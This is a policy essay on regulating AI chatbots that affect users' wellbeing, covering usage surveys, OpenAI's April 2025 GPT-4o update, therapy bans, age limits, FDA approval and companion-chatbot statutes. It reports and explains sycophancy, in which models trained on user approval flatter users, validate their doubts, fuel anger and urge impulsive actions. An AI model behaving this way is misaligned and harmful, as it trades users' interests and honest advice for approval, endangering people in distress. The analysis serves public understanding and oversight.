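# Regulating AI systems that affect users' wellbeing when their behaviour is poorly understood

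## Which systems these are, and what is not known about them

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots every week. Many talk to them about relationships, loneliness and illness, and some come to treat a chatbot as a friend or a therapist. Such use can affect their wellbeing, which here means their mental health, relationships, independence and satisfaction with life, as far as anyone can observe or report these. After several deaths and the first lawsuits, Australia, California and New York introduced enforceable rules for companion chatbots between August and November 2025 (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, 2026). The rule-makers had little evidence to work from, because the companies that build these systems cannot reliably predict what one will say to a particular person, and nobody has good measurements of what happens to that person afterwards.

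### Four kinds of system

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a company offers for many tasks, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, Chai, Nomi or Character.AI, is one that people use for a lasting social or romantic relationship, or that its maker designed for one. Makers of companion chatbots take the same kind of language model that assistants use and retrain or instruct it to keep up a single persona. Fraser and colleagues list the usual features: expressions of affection, memory for personal details, a customisable avatar, and in some products sexual roleplay or unprompted messages.

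Therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa offer mental health treatment or support. Of these systems, they are the most similar to products covered by existing law, since the UK regulates some digital products that diagnose or treat a mental condition as medical devices.

The software behind recommendation feeds, like those of TikTok and Instagram, ranks other people's posts rather than writing its own. It bases the ranking largely on predictions of how each user will react. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 72% said they spent their time online scrolling short-form content, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Six in ten said they often or always scrolled when lonely, and those who did rated it about as helpful as others rated time with a friend.

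These categories fit how companies sell their products better than how people use them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who turned to chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. The study was open to users of purpose-built therapy tools, but every participant relied on a general-purpose assistant. Most had started with work, coursework or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One noticed only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. A law that covers only products sold as companions or therapists would miss most of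 this use.

### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship run from 4% to nearly half, and much of the spread comes from what pollsters asked and whom they surveyed. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots. According to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among adults under 30, and only 4% used them for companionship.

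The figure in the Elon survey, from May 2026, was much larger, at 27% of American adults who use the internet. That figure includes anyone who had used a language model for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Of these people, 32% had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and 20% had turned to one when lonely. These are roughly 9% and 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's numbers.

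British figures also vary with the wording of the question. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 31% of regular users said they had sought personal and emotional support, a category that included help with decisions.

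Use is heavier among young people and people in distress. The research institute RAND found that in November 2025, 19% of American adolescents and young adults went to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from about 13% early that year (AAPP, *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*). Nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot (Insurance Journal, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*, 2026). Most importantly for regulators, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, rising to almost half among users in severe psychological distress.

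People use chatbots for mental health support partly because other care is scarce. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a poll for the charity Mental Health UK in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of those users, 41% gave ease of access as a reason and 24% gave long waits for other help.

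### How a chatbot acquires its conduct

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, correcting the numbers slightly after each guess. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it has no consistent manner because the text it learned from includes kind advice, cruel advice and nonsense.

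Further training shapes how the model responds. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals" that measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it.

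No programmer writes code that determines what the chatbot does when a user mentions a bereavement. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave, and it can place standing instructions (a "system prompt") before every conversation. Both influence the model, but neither works like a rule in ordinary software, which an engineer can look up and correct. To find out how a model behaves in a situation, someone has to put it in that situation and read the reply, and a differently worded message may get a different reply.

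Training of this kind can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or of their own interests. Suppose a user plans to quit a job and live on savings while writing a novel. Reply A calls the plan brave. Reply B asks how long the savings will last. The company's main signal, for accuracy and usefulness, gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. A second signal, for user approval, gives A 0.9 and B 0.5, because people often enjoy encouragement more than questions. (The figures are made up, as OpenAI gives no real ones.) If the total score is

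*w* × main signal + (1 − *w*) × approval,

then at *w* = 0.8 reply B wins by 0.58 to 0.50, and training pushes the model towards asking about the savings. At *w* = 0.6 reply A wins by 0.60 to 0.56. The balance tips once the main signal's weight falls below two thirds. Nobody has told the model to flatter anyone, and both signals measure something a company might reasonably want. Over a great many prompts, though, the small advantage of the pleasing reply becomes a habit.

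Approval is a poor guide here partly because a user can press the thumbs-up button seconds after reading a reply, long before acting on it. The scoring also cannot separate answers that people like for being right from answers they like for agreeing with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy to include responses that exploit quirks in human evaluators to look better without being better. Vecchione and colleagues blame commercial pressure to keep users engaged. That pressure may well make sycophancy worse, but the problem can arise without it, even at a company that wants only satisfied customers. The tendency also extends beyond one firm. Peart and colleagues cite a comparison in which 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In the Elon survey, 35% of the group said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

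### Three kinds of ignorance

People who call AI "unpredictable" often conflate three separate unknowns: what the model will say, how its words affect a particular person, and how often harm occurs across all users.

A model's response depends on the whole conversation, any stored information about the user, and the joint effect of many training changes. Small differences can change the response. Peart and colleagues found that four of six current models met support workers' standards in only 3–6% of conversations when signs of distress came out gradually, against 26–59% when the same signs arrived in one message. Testing can fill at least part of this gap in knowledge. Because the model is available, a tester can run the same conversation a thousand times, and a regulator can require realistic evaluations (tests of behaviour under set conditions) before release or have outsiders repeat them.

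Even a complete transcript would not show how a conversation affected the user. The same reassurance may calm one person and confirm another's delusion. It is also hard to predict how users will respond. According to research reviewed by Fraser and colleagues, loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense attachment to a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use, chatbot use led to loneliness, or something else caused both. More tests of the model will not answer these questions, which require controlled trials with people and follow-up over months. Until that evidence exists, protection has to work case by case. For instance, systems could detect trouble during a conversation and direct the user to human help, or the law could require companies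 to take reasonable care of users they have reason to think are at risk.

Hardly anyone outside the companies can measure how often these systems harm users. Chatbot use is harder to study than social media because the conversations are private, as Newsday noted in its coverage of the Elon survey. Fraser and colleagues caution that the known deaths and psychotic episodes do not establish general causation. These cases are probably also an undercount, since coroners and clinicians rarely record a person's dealings with AI.

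OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, the first figure means about 1.2 million people a week. Peart and colleagues report that figure as a share of users, but Fraser and colleagues report it as a share of interactions, which is a different quantity because one person may hold dozens of conversations. Under either reading it measures distress, and many of these people would have been in distress without a chatbot. Finding out whether ChatGPT adds to the problem or relieves it would require the base rate, which is how common such distress is among similar people who do not use it. Laboratory tests and lawsuits over single deaths cannot supply that rate. Getting it requires monitoring after release,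 systematic incident reports, and access to company data for outside researchers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One faulty update to ChatGPT exposed all three gaps within a week. OpenAI had put the model GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since revised it several times. On 24 April 2025 the company began to release another revision, and by the next day every user had it. The new version flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

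OpenAI published two explanations of the fault. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of 29 April, attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback. A much longer account followed on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he likened to a good engineering report on a system outage (Willison, 2025).

According to the longer account, the revision combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A lower *w* has a similar effect in the example above. In some cases the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse. OpenAI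 called this an "early assessment", so even the maker, with full access to the model and its training, was giving only a probable cause.

Before release, offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared test sets without live users, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are measures of approval, and the new reward signal had already trained the model to produce replies that won approval. Like the training, the test therefore could not show how the replies affected users' judgement or mood.

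Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but its release process included no test for it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process either. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' unease, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

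After about two days of real use, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. By then the sycophantic model had been in service for most of five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Neither account contains an estimate of how many people received harmful replies or what happened to them. OpenAI conceded that it had paid too little attention to how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

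OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the April statement, it had also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and let users choose among several default personalities. Neither document provides for anyone outside the company to check that it kept these promises. OpenAI did later consult 170 mental health experts, and it reported that, on its own test, compliance with its rules for responding to delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% with GPT-5.

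### Five positions

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about how to govern these systems. Some would restrict use, especially by children and for therapy, until a maker has shown that its system is safe. Others want written rules for how chatbots behave, such as a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine or to respond in a set way to signs of suicidal thinking. A third group would rely on liability, leaving companies free to design their products but making them pay when a defect or a lack of reasonable care causes harm. A fourth would have outside auditors test systems against agreed standards and would require companies to measure what happens to users after release. Supporters of light regulation would let companies set most guardrails (limits on what a system does or who may use it), because they expect hasty laws to cut people off from help that they value and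 cannot easily get elsewhere.

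## The case for restricting use until safety is shown

Software companies can normally release a product without approval, and a regulator who wants it withdrawn must first find evidence of harm. Advocates of restriction would reverse this for AI systems that act as therapists or as companions to children. The maker would have to show that its product was acceptably safe before releasing it, and people would go without it while the evidence was missing or unclear.

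Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, sponsored AB 1064, a 2025 California bill. According to the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill would have allowed companies to offer companion chatbots to minors only after ensuring that the chatbots met basic safety requirements.

Scott Parker, chief executive of the California Psychological Association, made a broader argument in a California State Senate press release, saying that "a chatbot cannot provide the clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that psychotherapy needs. Test results could not overcome this objection, because even a program that performed perfectly would have no professional licence that could be revoked. His argument would justify permanently reserving therapy for humans, whereas Common Sense Media's argument justifies only a delay because it depends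 on how little is known so far.

### Why the maker should carry the burden of proof

New versions of these systems reach large numbers of people almost at once. OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 reached ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users within about a day. If such a fault seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would seriously harm 5,000 people in the first week. A trial with 1,000 volunteers would have had about a 1% chance of including anyone who was harmed, so this example supports gradual release as much as testing beforehand.

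Some of the harm is also permanent. OpenAI could restore its previous model, but nobody can reverse a death or give a teenager back two years spent withdrawn from friends. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) linked the state's proposed ban on AI therapy to a wave of lawsuits alleging that chatbots had worsened individual users' mental health problems, in some cases leading to suicide.

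The best argument for requiring companies to show that their products are safe is that they are best placed to find out. A company has the conversation logs and can run experiments on its own system, while outsiders lack both the logs and the access. When the law presumes a product safe, the company loses nothing by not studying its effects, and studying them may produce evidence for people who sue it. If the law requires the study before release, a company that puts it off delays its own product. This argument holds even if most chatbots turn out to be harmless.

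US law already requires evidence of safety for some products before they are sold. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 100 people, Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, it required them to show that new medicines also worked. Since a 2008 law, toy makers have had to send children's products to accredited laboratories for tests on hazards such as lead. A talking toy with a chatbot inside has to pass these tests too, but they cover its materials and small parts, not what it says to a child.

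### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The idea that regulators may act before the science is settled is usually called the precautionary principle. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and governments adopted a cautious version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows governments to act early but does not require them to.

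The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners at a meeting in Wisconsin, set out a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It said that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Restricting chatbots until their makers show them to be safe follows the Wingspread Statement more closely than the Rio Declaration.

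The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precaution carries its own risks and a principle that forbids risky steps therefore forbids everything, including regulation. Slow approval of medicines, for instance, keeps dangerous drugs from patients but also keeps useful drugs from people who are dying. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some risks. They notice vivid events more than dull ones, and losses more than benefits they never received.

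His point fits chatbots well. A death after long conversations with a chatbot may lead to a lawsuit and a legislative hearing, but no one records it when a chatbot helps someone through a bad night, or when someone doesn't get through one because a ban removed the chatbot. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, made a practical version of this argument in California. According to So, its state director, Robert Boykin, said that every county was short of behavioural health workers and that the proposed law would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster.

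Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that counts harm on only one side. But it leaves open who should produce the evidence when the risks on both sides are unknown, and the argument from information is still a reason to put that burden on the maker. Sunstein also accepted precautions against catastrophic risks, and gave some extra weight to irreversible harm, provided the regulator takes the downsides of the precaution into account.

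### A rule for deciding

These considerations fit into a short formula. Let *p* be the chance that a system is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *e* the share of that loss a restriction would prevent, and *C* the cost of the restriction, including the benefits that users give up. A regulator should restrict when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a companion chatbot harms teenagers, puts the loss in that case at 100 units, and expects a restriction to prevent half of it. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units, so the restriction is worthwhile only if its drawbacks amount to less than that. If many teenagers would switch to a foreign app, the restriction might prevent only a quarter of the loss. The expected benefit would then be 5 units, and a restriction with drawbacks of 8 units would no longer be worthwhile. All these numbers are illustrative,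 and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Rearranging the formula shows how sure a regulator needs to be that a product is harmful. Restriction is justified when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*), which is 8 ÷ 50, or 16%, for the restriction with the lower *C*. A regulator can therefore be justified in restricting a product that is probably safe. But if a product has large benefits and the restriction is easy to evade, the threshold can exceed 100%, and then even certainty that the product is harmful would not justify restricting it.

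In practice, a regulator can wait, learn more and decide again, though the argument so far has assumed that it decides only once. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a step is irreversible, the chance to learn more before taking it has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

To see how much this matters, suppose the restriction that causes a loss of 12 does so over four years, at 3 a year. Suppose also that a study takes one year and then reveals for certain whether the chatbot is harmful. If it is, the preventable harm is 50. That harm might build up evenly, at 12.5 a year, and stop when the regulator withdraws the product. Or it might all occur in the first year of use, so that withdrawing the product afterwards would prevent none of it. The table gives the expected loss under each policy, which is the preventable harm it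 allows plus the loss from the restriction itself.

| Policy | Harm stops on withdrawal | First year does all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for all four years | 10 | 10 |
| Restrict for all four years | 12 | 12 |
| Allow for a year during the study, then restrict if harmful | 4.3 | 10 |
| Restrict for a year during the study, then allow if harmless | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Restricting the product for a year loses 3 units, plus a 20% chance of losing another 9 if the restriction has to stay, for an expected loss of 4.8. Allowing it for a year carries a 20% chance of 12.5 units of harm, or 2.5 on average, plus the same 1.8 for later restriction, for a total of 4.3. The regulator therefore does slightly better to allow the product and study it if the harm stops on withdrawal, but much better to restrict first if the harm is irreversible, even though a permanent restriction would be the worst policy.

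Waiting has no advantage if nobody does the study, or if the harm is so rare that only mass use could reveal it, since the regulator would then give up 3 units and learn nothing. So a temporary restriction needs a research plan and a condition for ending it. The risk of irreversible harm can also count against restriction, because a person in crisis who loses a source of help may suffer harm that no later change in the law can repair.

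### State bans on AI therapy

US states began by restricting AI in therapy, where licensing laws already determine who may practise. Illinois has been described as the first state to ban AI in therapy services, although Nevada's law took effect a month earlier, on 1 July 2025.

Illinois law prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and record-keeping, but needs the client's consent to record or transcribe a session with it. The professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Violations carry penalties of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

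Nevada addresses the same problem by restricting the product. An AI provider may not offer a system specifically designed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or claim that its system can provide such care. As in Illinois, professionals may use AI for administrative support but not in treating patients. The maximum penalty is $15,000.

Both laws would stop a company from selling an "AI therapist", but neither clearly covers a general-purpose assistant that answers someone who writes about a divorce. OpenAI, for example, does not sell ChatGPT as therapy and did not design it specifically for that purpose. Everyone Vecchione and colleagues followed relied on a general-purpose assistant, so *e* in the decision rule may be small. A ban could also remove products that clinicians helped design and leave people with general-purpose ones.

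Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists them alongside Illinois and Nevada as of 10 November, though "ban" is a loose word for these laws. Tennessee's, for example, is mainly about advertising, and forbids developers to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Such a law protects people from a false credential but does not restrict the conversation itself, so it takes little away from users and probably prevents less harm than a ban on the service.

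California nearly joined them. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026, with associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers as sponsors. The bill would have barred companies from marketing chatbots as therapists and required a licensed professional to assess any therapeutic decision made with AI. Providers would have needed patients' consent before using AI to record their sessions or triage them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) linked the bill to an overburdened care system and to people's overreliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight. Even a state licensing body, the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, had reservations, and its *Bill Analysis* (2026) gave its position as "support if amended".

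The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate approved the final text by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He objected mainly to its breadth, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill would have allowed software to score a mental health questionnaire, but only a professional to interpret the result. Newsom objected to requiring direct approval for routine screening, a complaint similar to TechNet's. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment.

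On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves to licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment. This gives California part of what SB 903's supporters wanted, but the law is written mainly for health facilities, where a clinician is already present, so it does less for people who talk to a chatbot at home.

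The Illinois and Nevada laws also give makers no way to show that a system is safe and then offer it. Even if a therapy chatbot succeeded in a trial, both states would continue to restrict its use unless legislators changed the law. Parker's argument about accountability can justify keeping the restriction in that case, but scientific uncertainty cannot, because it is a reason to wait for evidence and then act on it.

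### Bans on companion chatbots for minors

Proposals to keep children away from companion chatbots follow a different tradition, that of minimum ages for alcohol and gambling, which legislators set without asking whether each child would be harmed. Children are also less able than adults to judge a product built to seem fond of them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would prohibit companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify the age of every chatbot user. It would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide. The bill defines companions to include chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication.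 It is debatable whether this includes general-purpose assistants that have a warm manner and remember personal details, and the answer would affect most young users.

Congress had not enacted such a ban by the summer of 2026. In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as stepping into a policy vacuum left by Congress. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that this set up a clash with a package already passed by the House, which several senators called "toothless". A compromise between the chambers could easily leave out the GUARD Act's ban.

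New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when it gave final passage to S 9051. The bill would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s and let the state attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). Despite the headline, the bill still needed the governor's signature.

California's AB 1064 would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, PYMNTS reported. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it could effectively ban most chatbot use by young people (StateScoop, *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*).

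He had a point about the wording, because with enough attempts a tester can probably draw almost any kind of reply from almost any language model. Taken literally, "capable" sets a standard that no current system could meet. A workable version would specify how often a harmful reply may occur in a fixed set of realistic conversations, much as food law sets a permitted level for a contaminant. Legislators would then have to choose a number above zero, which is politically uncomfortable. In September 2026 California instead enacted SB 1119, which includes independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

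Opponents doubt that age-based bans would do much good. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argued that many copy ineffective social media measures, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, writing for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, because a ban also cuts children off from useful tools.

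A narrow ban would leave children with homework help and most other uses of AI, so they may well lose little. It is harder to argue that the ban would work, because a 15-year-old who loses access to a companion app can ask a general-purpose assistant to play the same character. Extending the ban to assistants would prevent this, but children would lose much more.

### Approval as a medical device

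Medical device law comes closest to what advocates of restriction ask for, since it lets a product onto the market once it passes a set test. In the United States, makers of most new kinds of device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. This means showing that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks for a defined group of patients.

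Whether the law applies to a product depends on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that increase patients' access to professionals. The agency infers intent largely from what a company claims in its labels, advertising and other statements.

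Companies can therefore stay outside the rules by choosing how they describe their products. Under a 2016 statute, software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA guidance also exempts low-risk "general wellness" products from device requirements, and claims about relaxation or managing stress count as wellness claims. A company that says its chatbot treats an anxiety disorder needs the agency's permission, but it probably doesn't if it says the chatbot helps people unwind after a hard day, even though the users may be the same people in the same distress. The agency could argue that a chatbot on which many suicidal people rely is not low-risk, but it would have to make that case about a product whose maker has never mentioned illness.

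Getting a product through FDA review is difficult but possible. In 2024 the agency cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app that guides adults with depression through fixed exercises and lessons. By November 2025 it had not authorised any mental health chatbot that composes its own replies. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) described the agency as "just beginning" to develop its framework for such products. Woebot, which delivered scripted therapy exercises, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Companies that made no medical claims did not face this expense, so for now the law puts the companies most willing to comply with it at a disadvantage.

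The FDA convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025. A key question, according to AGG's *Paranoid Android*, was whether mental health chatbots should be regulated as medical devices. The agency asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then riskier variants, such as one sold without a prescription. It asked what evidence to require before sale and what monitoring to require afterwards. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the outset that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The discussion therefore largely excluded the products most people use for support.

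The agency's revised guidance of January 2026 relaxed its wellness policy in at least one respect, giving makers of wearable sensors more room to avoid device rules if they make no medical claims. Congress could close the gap for chatbots by tying the legal test to actual use as well as to the maker's claims. If a company's logs showed that a substantial share of its users sought treatment for a mental illness from its chatbot, the company would have to supply evidence about that use. This rule would cover the large assistants, but it would also give companies a reason not to look at their logs unless the law required them to.

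### Products that keep changing

A common objection to approval systems is that they are designed for products that don't change. A pill keeps the same composition from year to year, but OpenAI revised GPT-4o several times in its first year. If every revision needed fresh approval, makers would either stop improving their products, including their safety, or always be offering versions older than the latest ones they had tested. But if revisions needed no approval, the original approval would soon apply to a system that no longer existed.

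US medical device law partly addresses the problem of products that change after approval. Since 2022, a statute has allowed makers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method and keeps the product's intended use the same. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

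For a therapy chatbot, a plan might allow retraining on new crisis conversations if the new version detects at least as many warning signs as the old one on test data not used in training. It could hardly allow the maker to replace the underlying model with a much larger one, since nobody could specify in advance what the change would do. A small company that rents its model from OpenAI or Google would also need a contract guaranteeing that its version stays available and unchanged for as long as patients rely on it, because the supplier may otherwise alter or retire the model on its own schedule.

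A plan of the kind the FDA uses could have helped catch the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update. Under FDA guidance, makers should assess the cumulative effect of their changes as well as each one separately, and OpenAI's problem came from the combination. But OpenAI's own release process did not include a test for sycophancy, and a plan with the same omission would have let the update through with the regulator's approval.

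## The case for written rules on how chatbots behave

A legislature can also leave chatbots on the market and set written rules for their behaviour. New York requires a companion chatbot to tell its user every three hours that it is not human, and China requires one to stop when the user asks to leave. Most American proposals in 2025 focused on transparency, safety protocols and protecting young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

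Rules of conduct need less evidence than an approval system does. Before a regulator can approve a therapy chatbot, someone has to decide what would count as proof of safety. To require chatbots to include a helpline number when they reply to a message about suicide, a legislature only has to judge that the user is better off seeing one. New York enacted a law of this kind in May 2025, and it took effect that November, while researchers still could not say whether companion chatbots harm people on balance.

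Companies and inspectors can also apply written rules without agreeing on how the model works inside. A company can meet the three-hour rule with a timer in its app, and an inspector can check it with a test account and a clock. A duty to notice suicidal thinking is harder to meet and to check, because a program has to interpret what users write and will make mistakes. A law can easily ensure that a company has such a program, but it can't easily ensure that the program works.

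Rules also protect a careful company from its competitors. Fraser and colleagues recount that when OpenAI reduced the simulated emotion and attachment typical of GPT-4o, users protested and some reported a sense of loss. The company brought the intimate features back, along with stronger safeguards. Replika had a similar experience. A company that makes its chatbot less affectionate may lose users to competitors, whereas a law requires every covered company to make the change at once. But the protests suggest that some users lose something they value, and a rule for every company makes it harder for them to find a replacement.

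### Three kinds of duty

Fraser and colleagues sort the duties into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" limit access and content. A lock keeps some people out, usually children, and a block stops the chatbot from producing certain material. Relational measures deal with the bond between user and chatbot, for example by reminding the user that the chatbot is a machine. Accountability measures, such as complaints systems and compliance reports, help outsiders find out what a company does and hold it responsible.

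They argue that good regulation needs all three, and that none of the regimes they examined (New York, California, Australia and OpenAI's own policies) combines them fully. OpenAI does the most to address the relationship, for instance by moving users in severe distress to a less emotive model, but nobody outside the company can enforce its policies.

| Rules | In force | What they cover | Maximum penalty |
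|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist | $2,500 per violation |
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | Systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | No fine, but injured users can sue |
| Australia, online safety code | 9 March 2026 | Services that can generate sexual, violent or self-harm material | A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply |
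| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Human-like services that offer continuing emotional interaction | 200,000 yuan, and closure of the service |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | All AI systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Systems that interact directly with people | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The size of a fine alone is a poor measure of how much pressure a law puts on a company. Under New York State's *Section 1703*, a violation that lasted a year could cost a company almost $5.5 million. China's highest fine is about $30,000, the same as two days of fines in New York. But Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would cost a popular app far more than any fine in the table's first few rows.

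### New York and California

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thinking or self-harm. If the protocol detects either, the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Both duties apply to users of any age.

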